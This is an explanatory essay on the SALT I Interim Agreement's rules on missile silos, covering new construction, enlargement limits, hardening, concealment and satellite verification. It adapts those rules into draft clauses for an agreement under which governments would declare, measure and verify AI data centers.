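# SALT I's rules on missile silos, and whether data centers could be hardened under similar ones

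## What SALT I was and why missile silos mattered

SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, was a negotiation over nuclear weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from November 1969 to May 1972. It produced two agreements, which President Richard Nixon and General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against missiles. The Interim Agreement, which contains the silo rules, limited offensive missile launchers for five years. Under it, neither country could start building new silos, greatly enlarge its old ones or deliberately conceal them from the other's satellites, but each could make its existing silos as strong as it liked. A similar combination of rules might be useful today, because governments may want to keep count of each other's AI data centers while protecting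 their own.

### Missiles, silos and the fear of a first strike

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile able to reach the other country's territory. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) applies to missiles with a range greater than the shortest distance between the northeastern edge of the mainland United States and the northwestern edge of the mainland Soviet Union, which the later *SALT II Treaty* puts at 5,500 kilometers. Each missile carries one or more warheads, which are the nuclear explosives. Some ICBMs of the period stood on "soft" pads at the surface, while others stood in silos, which are underground shafts with the equipment to fire them. Hardening a silo means strengthening it so that it survives a nearer or larger explosion.

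Silos were meant to protect missiles so that they could be used to retaliate. Each side hoped to deter an attack by threatening to answer it, and that threat depended on how many of its weapons would survive. A first strike aims to destroy those weapons before they can be used. Fixed missiles are especially exposed to a first strike because the attacker knows where they are. Even a fairly distant explosion can destroy a missile on an open pad, but the attacker must land a warhead close to a hardened silo to destroy the missile inside. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which the office of Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, prepared for the Moscow summit, applied this reasoning to the older Soviet missiles, which were large and "soft" and so most useful in a first strike. A country that cannot expect its missiles to survive an attack has a reason to fire them early.

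By the late 1960s, even hardened silos looked less safe than before. Some Soviet missiles could lift very heavy payloads (their "throw-weight"), and according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, Americans saw this as a possible threat to missiles in heavily protected sites. The United States was fitting its own missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several separate targets.

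MIRVs mattered so much because they shifted the advantage toward whoever shot first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 silos each and one warhead per missile. An attacker must use at least one missile for every silo it hopes to destroy, so it disarms itself about as fast as it disarms its victim. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can aim one warhead at each of the 1,000 silos using 334 missiles and keep 666 in reserve. Real warheads miss and fail, so a planner would want more than one per silo, but shooting first would still be more advantageous than it was with single-warhead missiles. Kissinger's office expected the American MIRV program to raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman force, the main US ICBMs, from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without adding launchers.

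### How the talks produced two agreements

In January 1964, before SALT began, the United States proposed that the two sides explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of their nuclear delivery vehicles. The Soviet Union declined because the United States was then well ahead in numbers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. President Lyndon Johnson announced in July 1968 that talks would begin, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the next month delayed them. The delegations first met in Helsinki on 17 November 1969.

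The two sides soon disagreed over which weapons to count. The Soviets wanted to include any weapon able to reach the other side's territory, which would have included American bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers but not Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. The Americans wanted to count only intercontinental systems. When the two sides could not agree on a comprehensive deal, the Soviets proposed limiting missile defenses and leaving offensive weapons for later. The Americans refused, arguing that limiting defenses alone would defeat the purpose of the talks. The deadlock lasted until 20 May 1971, when the two governments announced a compromise that combined a permanent treaty on defenses with "certain limitations" on offensive weapons.

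SALT I dealt with offense and defense together because a retaliatory missile must survive on the ground, and its warheads must then get through the attacker's defenses. Kissinger's office called the limit on Soviet defenses as critical as survival before launch. The ABM Treaty forbade nationwide defenses and allowed each country two small defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles in each. SALT I therefore strictly limited the interceptors that could protect silos by shooting down incoming warheads, but it did not restrict the concrete and steel around the missile.

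The Interim Agreement was a stopgap that entered into force on 3 October 1972 and was due to lapse after five years. The two sides hoped to have a fuller agreement by then. They had not reached one by September 1977, when each announced separately that it would keep observing the terms while the next round of talks, SALT II, continued. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

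### The count at signature

When the agreements were signed, the United States had 1,054 operational ICBM launchers and none under construction. The Department of State (1972), in its letter submitting the agreements to Nixon on 10 June 1972, put the Soviet total at "about 1,618" launchers operational or under active construction. Both figures exclude test and training launchers. The Soviet Union could finish the launchers it had already begun.

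The Soviet figure was an American estimate, though later summaries often omit this. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, for example, gives Moscow's limit as "its 1,618 silos". Neither the Interim Agreement nor any of the statements attached to it contains a number for either side's land-based launchers. The protocol sets numerical ceilings for launchers on submarines, but for ICBMs the parties promised only not to start building more. The exact total therefore mattered less, because an American analyst whose Soviet count was off by a few launchers could still recognize a violation from a new construction site where earlier photographs showed none.

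The gap of more than 500 launchers was the deal's most obvious political weakness in Washington. Kissinger's office expected critics to say that the agreement ratified "not parity but Soviet superiority". It planned to reply that a freeze would stop a Soviet program and no American one, because the Soviet Union had been adding some 200 ICBMs a year while the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers. The United States was also ahead in warheads and had about 450 B-52 bombers against roughly 190 Soviet heavy bombers, and the agreement did not limit either advantage. These were talking points for winning over Congress, and they put the bargain in its best light, but according to the FAS history, the number of American ICBMs had indeed not changed since 1967. Congress approved the agreement but asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to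 lower levels than the Soviet Union.

### Why the two sides counted launchers

The SALT I negotiators chose to limit launchers, even though warheads do the damage, largely because they could check launchers from a distance. Silos are dug in the open and stay where they are built. Missiles are built indoors, and a photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads are on the missile inside. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) describes a system that used satellite imaging instead of inspectors on the ground.

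SALT I did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count, so both countries were free to add more to the launchers they had. The two sides had tried to limit MIRVs but could not agree on how. According to Kissinger's office, which gives only the American side, the United States offered to restrict MIRV testing and deployment, which it considered the easiest activities to verify. By the same account, the Soviet Union wanted to restrict production and deployment instead, but would not accept the on-site inspection needed to check production. Mobile ICBMs were also left out, for a related reason. The United States wanted to ban them because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union objected, and the agreement covers only fixed launchers.

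The treaty term for this remote checking is "national technical means of verification". It refers to the satellites, radars and other sensors of its own that a country uses to check the other side's compliance without entering its territory. The agreement does not list the devices. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's devices or impede them by deliberate concealment. The Department of State's reading is that the ban on interference would rule out tampering with a satellite in orbit.

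### Where doubts went, and what the side statements were worth

Satellite photographs cannot always show whether a new hole in the ground is a missile silo or something permitted, and only its owner knows for certain. The ABM Treaty provided for a Standing Consultative Commission to handle such cases, and the Interim Agreement used the same body. The two governments founded it by a memorandum of 21 December 1972, and its first commissioners adopted its rules in Geneva on 30 May 1973, as the *Standing Consultative Commission Protocol* (1973) records. Under the *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations*, each country had one commissioner, the two took turns chairing, and the proceedings stayed private unless both agreed to publish them.

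The Department of State expected one side to use the commission to raise doubts based on what its sensors had detected, and the other could volunteer information to resolve them. The commission also had to agree on procedures for dismantling old launchers. Each country had one commissioner, so neither could outvote the other, and NTI notes that the agreement had no mechanism for dealing with non-compliance. A government that remained dissatisfied could protest through other channels or, if it judged its supreme interests to be in danger, withdraw on six months' notice.

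Many of the doubts would be about wording, and much of the important wording was outside the agreement's eight articles, in three kinds of attached text. The heads of the two delegations, Gerard Smith for the United States and Vladimir Semenov for the Soviet Union, initialed a set of agreed statements on the day of signature. One of these commits each side not to "significantly" increase the dimensions of its silos. Common understandings were less formal. In one, Smith stated that "significantly" meant no more than 10–15 percent, and Semenov replied that this matched the Soviet understanding. Nobody initialed the exchange, but both sides had agreed on the record, and either could hold the other to it.

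Unilateral statements recorded what one side wanted and had failed to get. After giving up its proposed ban on mobile ICBMs, the American delegation declared that it would consider their deployment "inconsistent with the objectives" of the agreement. The Soviet delegation claimed a right to more submarines if America's NATO allies built more of theirs, and Smith twice rejected the claim. Each side used such statements to warn the other how it would react, but they did not oblige the other side to do anything. In SALT II, Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the agreed statements and common understandings, which left less room to argue about the status of those documents.

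### AI agreements in December 2026

Nothing comparable yet exists for AI. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in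 military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report that places their next meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. None of the measures announced so far limits computing capacity or gives either country a way to check the other's.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,386 employees of AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, which they said the world lacks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called on laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards in place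 before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If governments ever turn ideas like these into an agreement between rivals, they will need something they can count.

Data centers are an obvious candidate for rules like SALT I's. The relevant ones hold accelerators, which are chips specialized for training and running AI models. Their size is commonly given either as electric power, in megawatts, or as computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 accelerator. 10,000 H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts. Like a silo, a large data center is expensive, stays in one place and is hard to build unnoticed. It could also become a target for sabotage or missiles, so its owner may want to put it behind thicker walls. A rival watching by satellite might then wonder whether the new concrete was there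 to protect the machines or to hide more of them. Under a rule modeled on SALT I, each country would declare the location and capacity of its data centers and could harden those sites as much as it liked. It would also have to declare any new or buried capacity, and failing to report any would be a violation. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced such a proposal. It is unclear whether a rule that worked for missile silos, which satellites could count one by one, would also work for buildings whose importance depends on the chips inside.

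## What the SALT I rules allowed, capped and banned

Articles I, II, IV and V of the Interim Agreement contain the rules for silos, and the attached statements add details. None of these texts mentions hardening, but each country could strengthen its silos because Article IV let it modernize its launchers and no clause limited how strong a launcher could be.

### New, unfinished and relocated silos

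Article I of the *Interim Agreement* committed the two countries not to start building additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. According to the Department of State, this covered soft pads as well as silos, and neither country could resume work on a launcher it had abandoned earlier. Launchers for fractional orbital bombardment systems, which send a warhead part of the way around the Earth in a low orbit, also counted as ICBM launchers.

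A country might have rushed to start new silos in the five weeks between the signing and the July date, but the negotiators had already closed this gap. On 6 May, Semenov said that the Soviet Union was prepared to observe both SALT I agreements from the day of signature. The American delegation accepted on 20 May, adding its understanding that neither side would do anything before the agreements entered into force that they would prohibit afterward.

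Article I does not mention relocation but rules it out in practice, as the introduction to the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement* notes. To move a missile from an exposed plain to a better-protected valley, a country would have had to dig a new silo, which was banned even if it filled in the old one. It therefore had to protect each silo where it stood. The text is less clear about whether a country could replace a soft pad with a silo on the same spot. From above, the digging would have looked like work on a new launcher, but the number of launchers would have stayed the same.

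The agreed statement let the Soviet Union finish launchers that were "under active construction" on the date of signature, but the attached texts do not define the phrase. On 23 May, three days before the signing, the American delegation was still trying to agree on the meaning of "under construction" for submarine launchers, according to a telegram in the Office of the Historian's edition of the SALT records. *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1973), the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), criticized the phrase because it could refer to several stages of manufacture, which had confused estimates of Soviet strength. The ambiguity was probably less serious for silos than for submarines, because work on a silo begins with a large hole in open ground.

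The number of land-based launchers could go down. Under Article III and the protocol, a country that wanted more submarine launchers than a set level had to dismantle an equal number of older launchers on land or on older submarines. The United States could have traded in its 54 Titan launchers. SIPRI calculated that the Soviet Union would have 1,408 land-based launchers left by May 1977 if it traded in as many old ones as the rules allowed. Neither country could reverse such a trade, because Article I barred it from building the land-based launchers again.

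### Newer missiles in existing silos

Article II forbids converting launchers for light missiles, or for older types first deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ICBMs. The Department of State listed the American Minuteman and the Soviet SS-11 and SS-13 as light missiles, and the American Titan and the Soviet SS-7 and SS-8 as older types. The only modern heavy missile then in service was the Soviet SS-9. SIPRI thought that an SS-9 could carry a warhead of 20–25 megatons, compared with two megatons at most for a Minuteman.

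Articles I and II together froze the number of launchers for modern heavy missiles. The Soviet Union could not dig new silos for the SS-9 or convert its other silos to take it, so it was limited to the SS-9 silos it already had or was building. The agreement does not give their number. A *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* for Nixon put it at 313, as did SIPRI. Kissinger gave the figure as 308 a few years later, according to minutes in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

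Article IV allows "modernization and replacement" of the missiles and launchers that the agreement covers, subject to its other provisions. The Department of State said, for example, that the United States could still convert its silos to hold Minuteman III, the version with multiple warheads. During the Moscow summit, Brezhnev worried that the word "replacement" would let the military swap one missile for a more powerful one and keep the factories working at full capacity, according to the American *Memorandum of Conversation* published by the Office of the Historian. Nixon answered that the Soviet side had proposed the wording, Kissinger added that it had been in the drafts since January 1971, and Brezhnev let it stand. Both governments therefore knew that the agreement left them a great deal of room to improve their missiles.

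### How much larger a silo could become

Without a further limit, a country could have used Article IV to rebuild a small silo as a much larger one. Nixon raised this with Brezhnev at the same meeting. He expected critics in the Senate to say that a country could double the size of its missiles and call it modernization, so he suggested limiting any increase to about 15 percent. Brezhnev was willing to set the limit as a percentage but wanted to consult his colleagues about the figure. Nixon had also suggested that the Americans could state their interpretation on their own, but Brezhnev wanted a joint commitment and asked what kind of agreement would need such statements.

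At that stage the two leaders were discussing limits on the size of both missiles and silos. The resulting agreed statement covers only silos, whose dimensions "will not be significantly increased" during modernization and replacement. Brezhnev may have thought this was enough. "You cannot put large missiles into small holes," he said irritably on 23 May, in an exchange the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the records came out. Kissinger replied that it was more complicated than that, and the Soviet SS-19 missile later proved him right.

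A *Memorandum of Conversations* from 25 May shows that the two sides were still negotiating the wording the day before the signing. The Soviets had offered a text under which silos could not grow at all. When Kissinger returned with his government's acceptance, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that silos should not be "substantially" increased, and called this a concession to the Americans. Kissinger told Gromyko that he was withdrawing from an agreed position. He then asked whether the Soviets would accept 10–15 percent, and Gromyko said that "in general" they would.

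When they met again at 11:30 that night, Kissinger suggested using the word "significantly" and explaining in an agreed interpretation that it meant 10–15 percent. Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, thought this too specific for such a big document and asked what they would do about an increase of 15½ percent. He also recalled that the Americans had earlier proposed several versions of the limit, some in percentages and some in cubic meters. The common understanding that Smith and Semenov reached the next day included the 10–15 percent figure.

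Smirnov's question was fair, because the common understanding is loosely written. It limits any enlargement to "10-15 percent of the present dimensions", which is a range instead of a single number, so the two sides could have disagreed about whether a 12 percent enlargement was allowed. The text also doesn't specify whether "dimensions" means depth, diameter or volume. Neither side had to tell the other what its "present dimensions" were, so each had to rely on its own measurements of the other's silos.

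The vagueness also affected hardening. If "dimensions" meant the inside of the shaft, a country could add as much concrete around the outside as it liked. If the word meant the whole structure, thick new walls would have used up some of the 10–15 percent. The American arguments in Moscow suggest the first reading, since Nixon was worried about bigger missiles and a thicker outer wall does not make room for one. But neither the agreed statement nor the common understanding specifies which reading applies.

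### Test launchers, and a warning about letters

The freeze on new construction did not apply to launchers used for testing missiles and training crews. Another agreed statement prohibits any "significant increase" in their number, but the two sides did not define "significant" here. They also agreed to build or convert ICBM launchers at test ranges only for testing and training.

The Department of State added that a country could also build test and training launchers at its operational missile bases. This could cause trouble because if a satellite photographed a new silo in an operational missile field, the owner could say it was for training, and the photograph would not show whether that was true.

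These agreed statements are best looked up by their wording, because different prints give them different letters. The statement on silo dimensions is C in the version on the Federation of American Scientists' website and in the National Academies' reprint of the *Interim Agreement*. The editors added those letters, according to both versions. The White House text in the Aerospace Corporation's copy puts the statements on the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement in one sequence, so the statement on silo dimensions is J, and C is about the distance between the two areas that each country could defend with interceptors. The letters of the common understandings also vary, although the one on silo dimensions is A in all three.

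### What counted as concealment

The first paragraph of Article V requires each party to use its national technical means in line with generally recognized principles of international law. In the second, each party promises not to interfere with the other's. Article V gave a legal basis to spying by satellite, although neither government had admitted to having photographic reconnaissance satellites. SIPRI estimated that these made up about 40 percent of the several hundred satellites the two countries had launched in the previous ten years.

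The third paragraph forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means of compliance" with the agreement. This covers only concealment that is deliberate and makes it harder to check one of the agreement's own rules. A country could therefore keep the thickness of its silo doors secret, since no rule limited it. A large cover over a silo being rebuilt would be different. It might keep rain off wet concrete, but it would also prevent the other side from seeing whether the silo was growing by more than the permitted amount.

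The paragraph ends by exempting each country's "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a country that had always assembled its missiles indoors could keep doing so. But the agreement doesn't describe what those practices were in May 1972. If a country began to use covers more widely, its rival would have to show from old photographs that this was new. The two governments later argued about this kind of case.

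The American delegation was particularly worried about roofs. On 20 May it made a unilateral statement headed "Covered Facilities", in which it stressed the importance of Article V and mentioned "fitting out or berthing submarines". SIPRI also gave roofing over submarine pens as an example of forbidden concealment. Neither mentioned covers over silos. The concern about submarines is understandable because the agreement limited their number, and a roof could hide how many were in port.

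### Why hardening was legal

The legal argument for hardening starts with Article IV, which lets the two countries modernize their launchers. A silo with a stronger door or better shock absorbers is a modernized launcher. Even without Article IV, a state may generally do anything it has not agreed to give up, and neither country had agreed to give up hardening. The Department of State went through the agreement clause by clause in June 1972 and did not mention hardening.

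Kissinger came close to stating the rule in Moscow. He proposed that the volume of missiles and silos should not increase significantly, then told Brezhnev, "Other modernization would be permitted." The National Security Council paper likewise allows silos to be modified, but "not to a significant degree", and adds, "Modernization is permitted." Brezhnev seems to have understood the deal the same way. In a later conversation with Kissinger, recorded in another *Memorandum of Conversation*, he recalled the two sides agreeing that they "could make the necessary improvements". None of these remarks specifically mentions hardening, but all of them treat improvements as allowed unless a particular limit applies.

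SIPRI was more explicit, writing that there were "no restrictions whatsoever" on improving the quality of missiles and their launchers, including their survivability, accuracy, penetrability and range. The only limit on quality it found in the offensive agreement was on the size of launchers. SIPRI considered this "a major weakness of SALT I" because it expected the two countries to compete in technology instead of numbers. The criticism is stronger for accuracy than for survivability, because a more accurate missile threatens the other side's silos, while a stronger silo only protects its owner's missiles. The other side may still respond to stronger silos by building better weapons to destroy them.

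The same delegations wrote technical rules about protection into the ABM Treaty, so reluctance to write such rules does not explain the silence. The treaty limits the product of some radars' power in watts and antenna area in square meters. It also sets the radius of each defended area and the minimum distance between the two. The United States objected in advance to one way of protecting a fixed installation. It declared that putting more anti-aircraft missiles around the Soviet Union's large early-warning radars would be inconsistent with the treaty, because those radars might help guide missile-defense interceptors.

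The Office of the Historian's *Index* to the American SALT I records also suggests that the argument within the US government was about interceptors. It lists seven documents under "Hard-Site Defense", the use of interceptors to defend silos, but has no entry for hardening. However, an index is only a rough guide to what officials discussed, and some of the documents about ICBMs may well deal with the strength of silos.

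The debate in Congress seems to have had a similar focus. William Van Cleave, a critic of the agreements, testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 1972 and listed the drawbacks that he said even supporters had to admit (reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2022). The Soviet Union could have far more launchers and throw-weight, and the United States could use interceptors to defend only one of its ICBM fields. The second drawback was a limit on protecting missiles, but it came from the ABM Treaty.

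The best clue to why neither side tried to limit hardening is a statement the American delegation made on 9 May 1972. The delegation said the next round of talks should reduce "threats to the survivability of our respective strategic retaliatory forces", which meant Soviet forces as well as American ones. A limit on hardening would have worked against that aim by keeping silos easy to destroy. It would also have restricted work that both countries might want to do on their own missiles, and it could have undercut the claim Kissinger's office planned to make to Congress that the freeze stopped no American program.

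Such a limit would also have been hard to check. A satellite can show roughly how wide a silo is, but not how much steel is in its walls or how well its springs would protect the missile from shock. These reasons fit what the two governments said and did, but they are inferences. The negotiators may simply have seen no reason to discuss a measure that neither side found threatening.

### What the agreement left out

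Mobile ICBMs would have offered another way to protect missiles, because a moving launcher is hard to target. SIPRI noted that they could be "highly resistant to counter-attack". The Soviet Union argued that a freeze should not apply to them because neither side had any, and it also opposed banning them in a later agreement. By 20 May the United States had reduced its proposed ban to a unilateral statement. At the summit Nixon told Brezhnev that they could drop the matter, though some Americans thought the Soviets already had mobile missiles.

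Mobility and hardening both make missiles more likely to survive an attack, but the United States tried to ban only mobility, because it makes verification difficult. A hardened silo stays in place, so the other side can still count it. The Americans were apparently willing to let the Soviet Union protect its missiles as long as they could keep track of the launchers.

The two sides also did not agree on what a "heavy" missile was, even though Article II depends on the term. In a unilateral statement drafted by 23 May and made on 26 May, the American delegation said it regretted this and would treat as heavy any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service. According to the Department of State, that was the SS-11. Brezhnev had objected to one-sided interpretations of this sort. Kissinger later acknowledged, in the minutes at the Ford library,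 that the two sides had never agreed on the definition.

Neither country had to declare how many silos it had. The Soviet government never published its figures, and Brezhnev later reminded Kissinger that it was the Americans who had made the numbers public. According to SIPRI, the United States stated as a precaution that it was assuming 1,618 Soviet launchers, and that a significantly higher number would call a basic premise of the agreement into question.

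Finally, neither country had to admit inspectors. SIPRI reported that American officials now considered satellites and other remote sensors much better than on-site inspection for monitoring the number of weapons. These sensors would have been of little help in checking a rule about the strength of a silo or the contents of a closed building, but the Interim Agreement contains no such rule.

The following table sets out the main rules. It identifies the agreed statements by subject because of the differences in lettering.

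| Act | Rule | Source clause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a new fixed ICBM launcher | Banned | Article I |
| Moving a silo to a new site | Banned in effect | Article I |
| Finishing a launcher under active construction on 26 May 1972 | Allowed | Agreed statement on launchers under construction |
| Converting a light or older launcher for a modern heavy missile | Banned | Article II |
| Putting a newer missile in an existing silo | Allowed, within the limits on heavy missiles and silo size | Article IV |
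| Enlarging a silo | Capped at 10–15 percent | Agreed statement and common understanding on silo dimensions |
| Hardening a silo where it stands | Allowed, with no limit on strength | Article IV; no clause forbids it |
| Adding test and training launchers | No "significant" increase | Agreed statement on test and training launchers |
| Interfering with the other side's satellites | Banned | Article V, paragraph 2 |
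| Deliberately concealing something that the agreement limits | Banned | Article V, paragraph 3 |
| Continuing existing construction and assembly practices | Allowed | Article V, paragraph 3 |
| Deploying mobile ICBMs | Not covered; the United States objected | US unilateral statement of 20 May 1972 |
| Treating a missile much larger than the SS-11 as "light" | No agreed definition; the United States objected | US unilateral statement of 26 May 1972 |
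| Declaring the number of silos or admitting inspectors | Not required | No clause |

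## How the same rules would read for data centers

Most of the 1972 silo rules have an obvious counterpart in a data center agreement. The definitions would be difficult to write, because one data center can have many times the computing capacity of another the same size. Listing the sites would also be difficult, and SALT I never required such a list.

### The argument for permitting hardening

Governments will probably protect their most valuable computing sites even if an agreement forbids it. Only a major nuclear power could threaten a missile silo, but a data center also has to withstand saboteurs, drones and storms, and the strikes on data centers in 2026 made the danger of attack hard to dismiss. A government that promised one rival not to harden its data centers would also leave them vulnerable to other attackers.

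A ban on hardening would also be difficult to write. Operators already protect data centers against floods, fires and power cuts, and much of this work would also help in an attack. Someone would have to decide whether a concrete roof was meant to withstand hurricanes or bombs, and the owner could always say hurricanes.

Allowing thick walls might even make cheating easier to spot. Under a ban, a government that wanted them would build them under covers, and its rival could not tell whether the covers hid walls or extra machines. Without the ban, governments would have less reason to cover their sites, so a covered one would look more suspicious. Since extra concrete adds no computing capacity, the agreement could then focus on how much capacity each country has and whether any of it is hidden.

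This reasoning rests on a prediction about governments, and the ABM Treaty, part of SALT I, is a counterexample. Its limits on missile defenses show that rivals sometimes agree to leave valuable things exposed when protecting them would weaken the other side's ability to retaliate. Anyone who wants to permit hardening therefore has to show that a well-protected data center would not alarm a rival in a similar way.

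### From a ban to a list

SALT I banned new ICBM launchers, whereas this agreement would let countries build new data centers as long as they declared them. Countries would be hard to persuade to accept a ban, because companies in many of them are still building data centers, often for ordinary business, while the United States had no plans for more ICBMs in 1972. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of the power data centers used. The share has probably grown since, but a freeze on all large data centers would still stop a great deal of work unrelated to AI.

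A rule requiring countries to declare their data centers is weaker than a ban on building new ones. Under SALT I, a photograph of a new silo in a missile field was strong evidence of a violation. To show a violation of a declaration rule, someone would have to check the photographed data center against the declared list and establish that it held accelerators. The rule also wouldn't limit capacity, so a country could increase its capacity tenfold and still comply if it reported every data hall. Its rival would get only early warning of the expansion.

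The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, made a similar change for silos. The treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists' website contains no general ban on new silos. A country could dig a silo for a lighter missile if it reported the work and stayed within the treaty's ceilings, including one of 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It could build new silos for heavy missiles only to replace old ones. A data center agreement could likewise begin with declarations and add a ceiling on total capacity later.

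SALT I also required almost no declarations. The exception was an agreed statement, included in the Federation of American Scientists copy of the Interim Agreement, that called for "timely notification" when a country dismantled old launchers to replace them with new ones on submarines. The other side would learn from this notice which launchers were gone, but would have to count the rest itself.

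The two governments recorded agreed figures in SALT II. On 18 June 1979 their chief negotiators, Ralph Earle and Viktor Karpov, signed a memorandum on how many weapons each country had held the previous November, in ten categories. The memorandum, which appears in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, lists 1,054 ICBM launchers for the United States and 1,398 for the Soviet Union. Each negotiator also signed a statement of his country's figures as of 18 June. Between November and June the Soviet total stayed at 1,398, but the number of launchers for missiles with multiple warheads rose from 576 to 608, a change that the total alone would not have shown.

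SALT II would have required the two sides to update this data base at every regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission, but the treaty never entered into force. The data base gave only totals, not the location of each launcher, so an analyst could not use it to check individual silos in a photograph.

START added locations and deadlines. Its *Protocol on Notifications*, also on the Federation of American Scientists' website, required a full set of data within 30 days of the treaty taking effect and an updated set every six months. Each country had to report most changes within five days, with coordinates. It had to announce a new facility at least 30 days before missiles or other listed items appeared there, and report a new silo's coordinates and intended missile type within five days of starting to dig.

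These notices were meant to help each side understand activity that its satellites and other sensors had detected, and prepare for inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*. The later New START treaty kept this combination of satellites, notices and inspections. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes a database of numbers, types and locations, with notifications and inspections to confirm them. A data center agreement that borrowed START's declarations but relied on satellites alone to verify them would therefore lack an important part of the model.

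*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats false declarations and incomplete ones as separate problems. Governments would have to check that declared computing is what its owner claims, and also that nobody is running large AI workloads undeclared, whether in a known data center or a hidden one. The paper gives satellite images, the main tool for verifying SALT I, only a supplementary role. The agreement must settle what has to be declared before governments can check for hidden sites.

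### What to count

SALT I counted missile launchers, and an agreement on data centers also needs a unit of measurement. Negotiators could choose floor area, electrical supply, cooling capacity or the number of accelerators.

Floor area would be the easiest to check, since a satellite can measure a roof, but it is also the poorest guide to computing capacity. An owner can add a basement, pack the racks more densely or replace ordinary servers with accelerators without changing the size of the roof.

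Electrical supply is a better guide because every chip needs power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, slightly more than the 5 megawatts implied by the rule of thumb of 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips. Substations and overhead lines usually stand in the open, and utilities keep records of what they connect. But a site can also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that US naval reactors each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so a determined state might not need the grid. The unit should therefore be the site's total supply, from the grid and its own generators. Negotiators would have to decide how to treat emergency generators, which are normally off but could power extra machines if the owner kept them running.

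Megawatts also become a looser measure of computing over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing chips can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site that kept replacing its chips could do about ten times as much computing on the same power supply after five years, the planned length of the Interim Agreement.

A data center's cooling capacity is closely related to its power use, because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. Unexpectedly large cooling equipment could therefore reveal a site with hidden generators. But the amount of equipment also depends on the climate and on how many spare units the owner installs. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could fairly easily hide the difference between cooling for AI chips and cooling for other machines. Hardening would make the problem worse, because an owner worried about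 attack would want to put exposed chillers under cover. Cooling would work better as a cross-check on declared power than as a legal limit.

Accelerators are closest to what the agreement is about, and Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings, but a satellite cannot count chips indoors. The parties would also have to agree on which chips qualify. American export controls define restricted chips by total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets them for data centers, and the US government has already had to revise its criteria. A plain count would also repeat SALT I's problem with warheads, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones, so the parties would need to convert each new model into H100-equivalents.

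An agreement should probably set its limits in megawatts of total supply, which the other side has some chance of checking, and also require each declaration to give the accelerators in H100-equivalents. The other side could not easily verify the chip figure without inspectors or a chip registry, but the figure would still have some value because a government that signed a false number would risk exposure by a whistleblower.

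### The draft clauses

The table pairs the SALT I rules with clauses that would serve the same purpose for data centers. The numbers in the right-hand column are starting points for negotiation, and most come from SALT I, START or the size thresholds that Scher and Thiergart discuss.

| Subject | SALT I rule for silos | Draft clause for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Existing sites | No new launchers after 1 July 1972; no list | On the freeze date, each party lists every data center above 5 megawatts, with its location, boundary, electrical supply and accelerators |
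| Unfinished sites | A party may finish launchers under active construction | A party may finish any hall whose foundations it had poured by the freeze date, and must list it |
| Hardening | No limit | A party may strengthen any listed site if the work adds no electrical supply and no room for accelerators |
| Enlargement | No more than 10–15 percent in a silo's dimensions | A party may not raise the supply to a site's listed halls more than 15 percent above the original figure |
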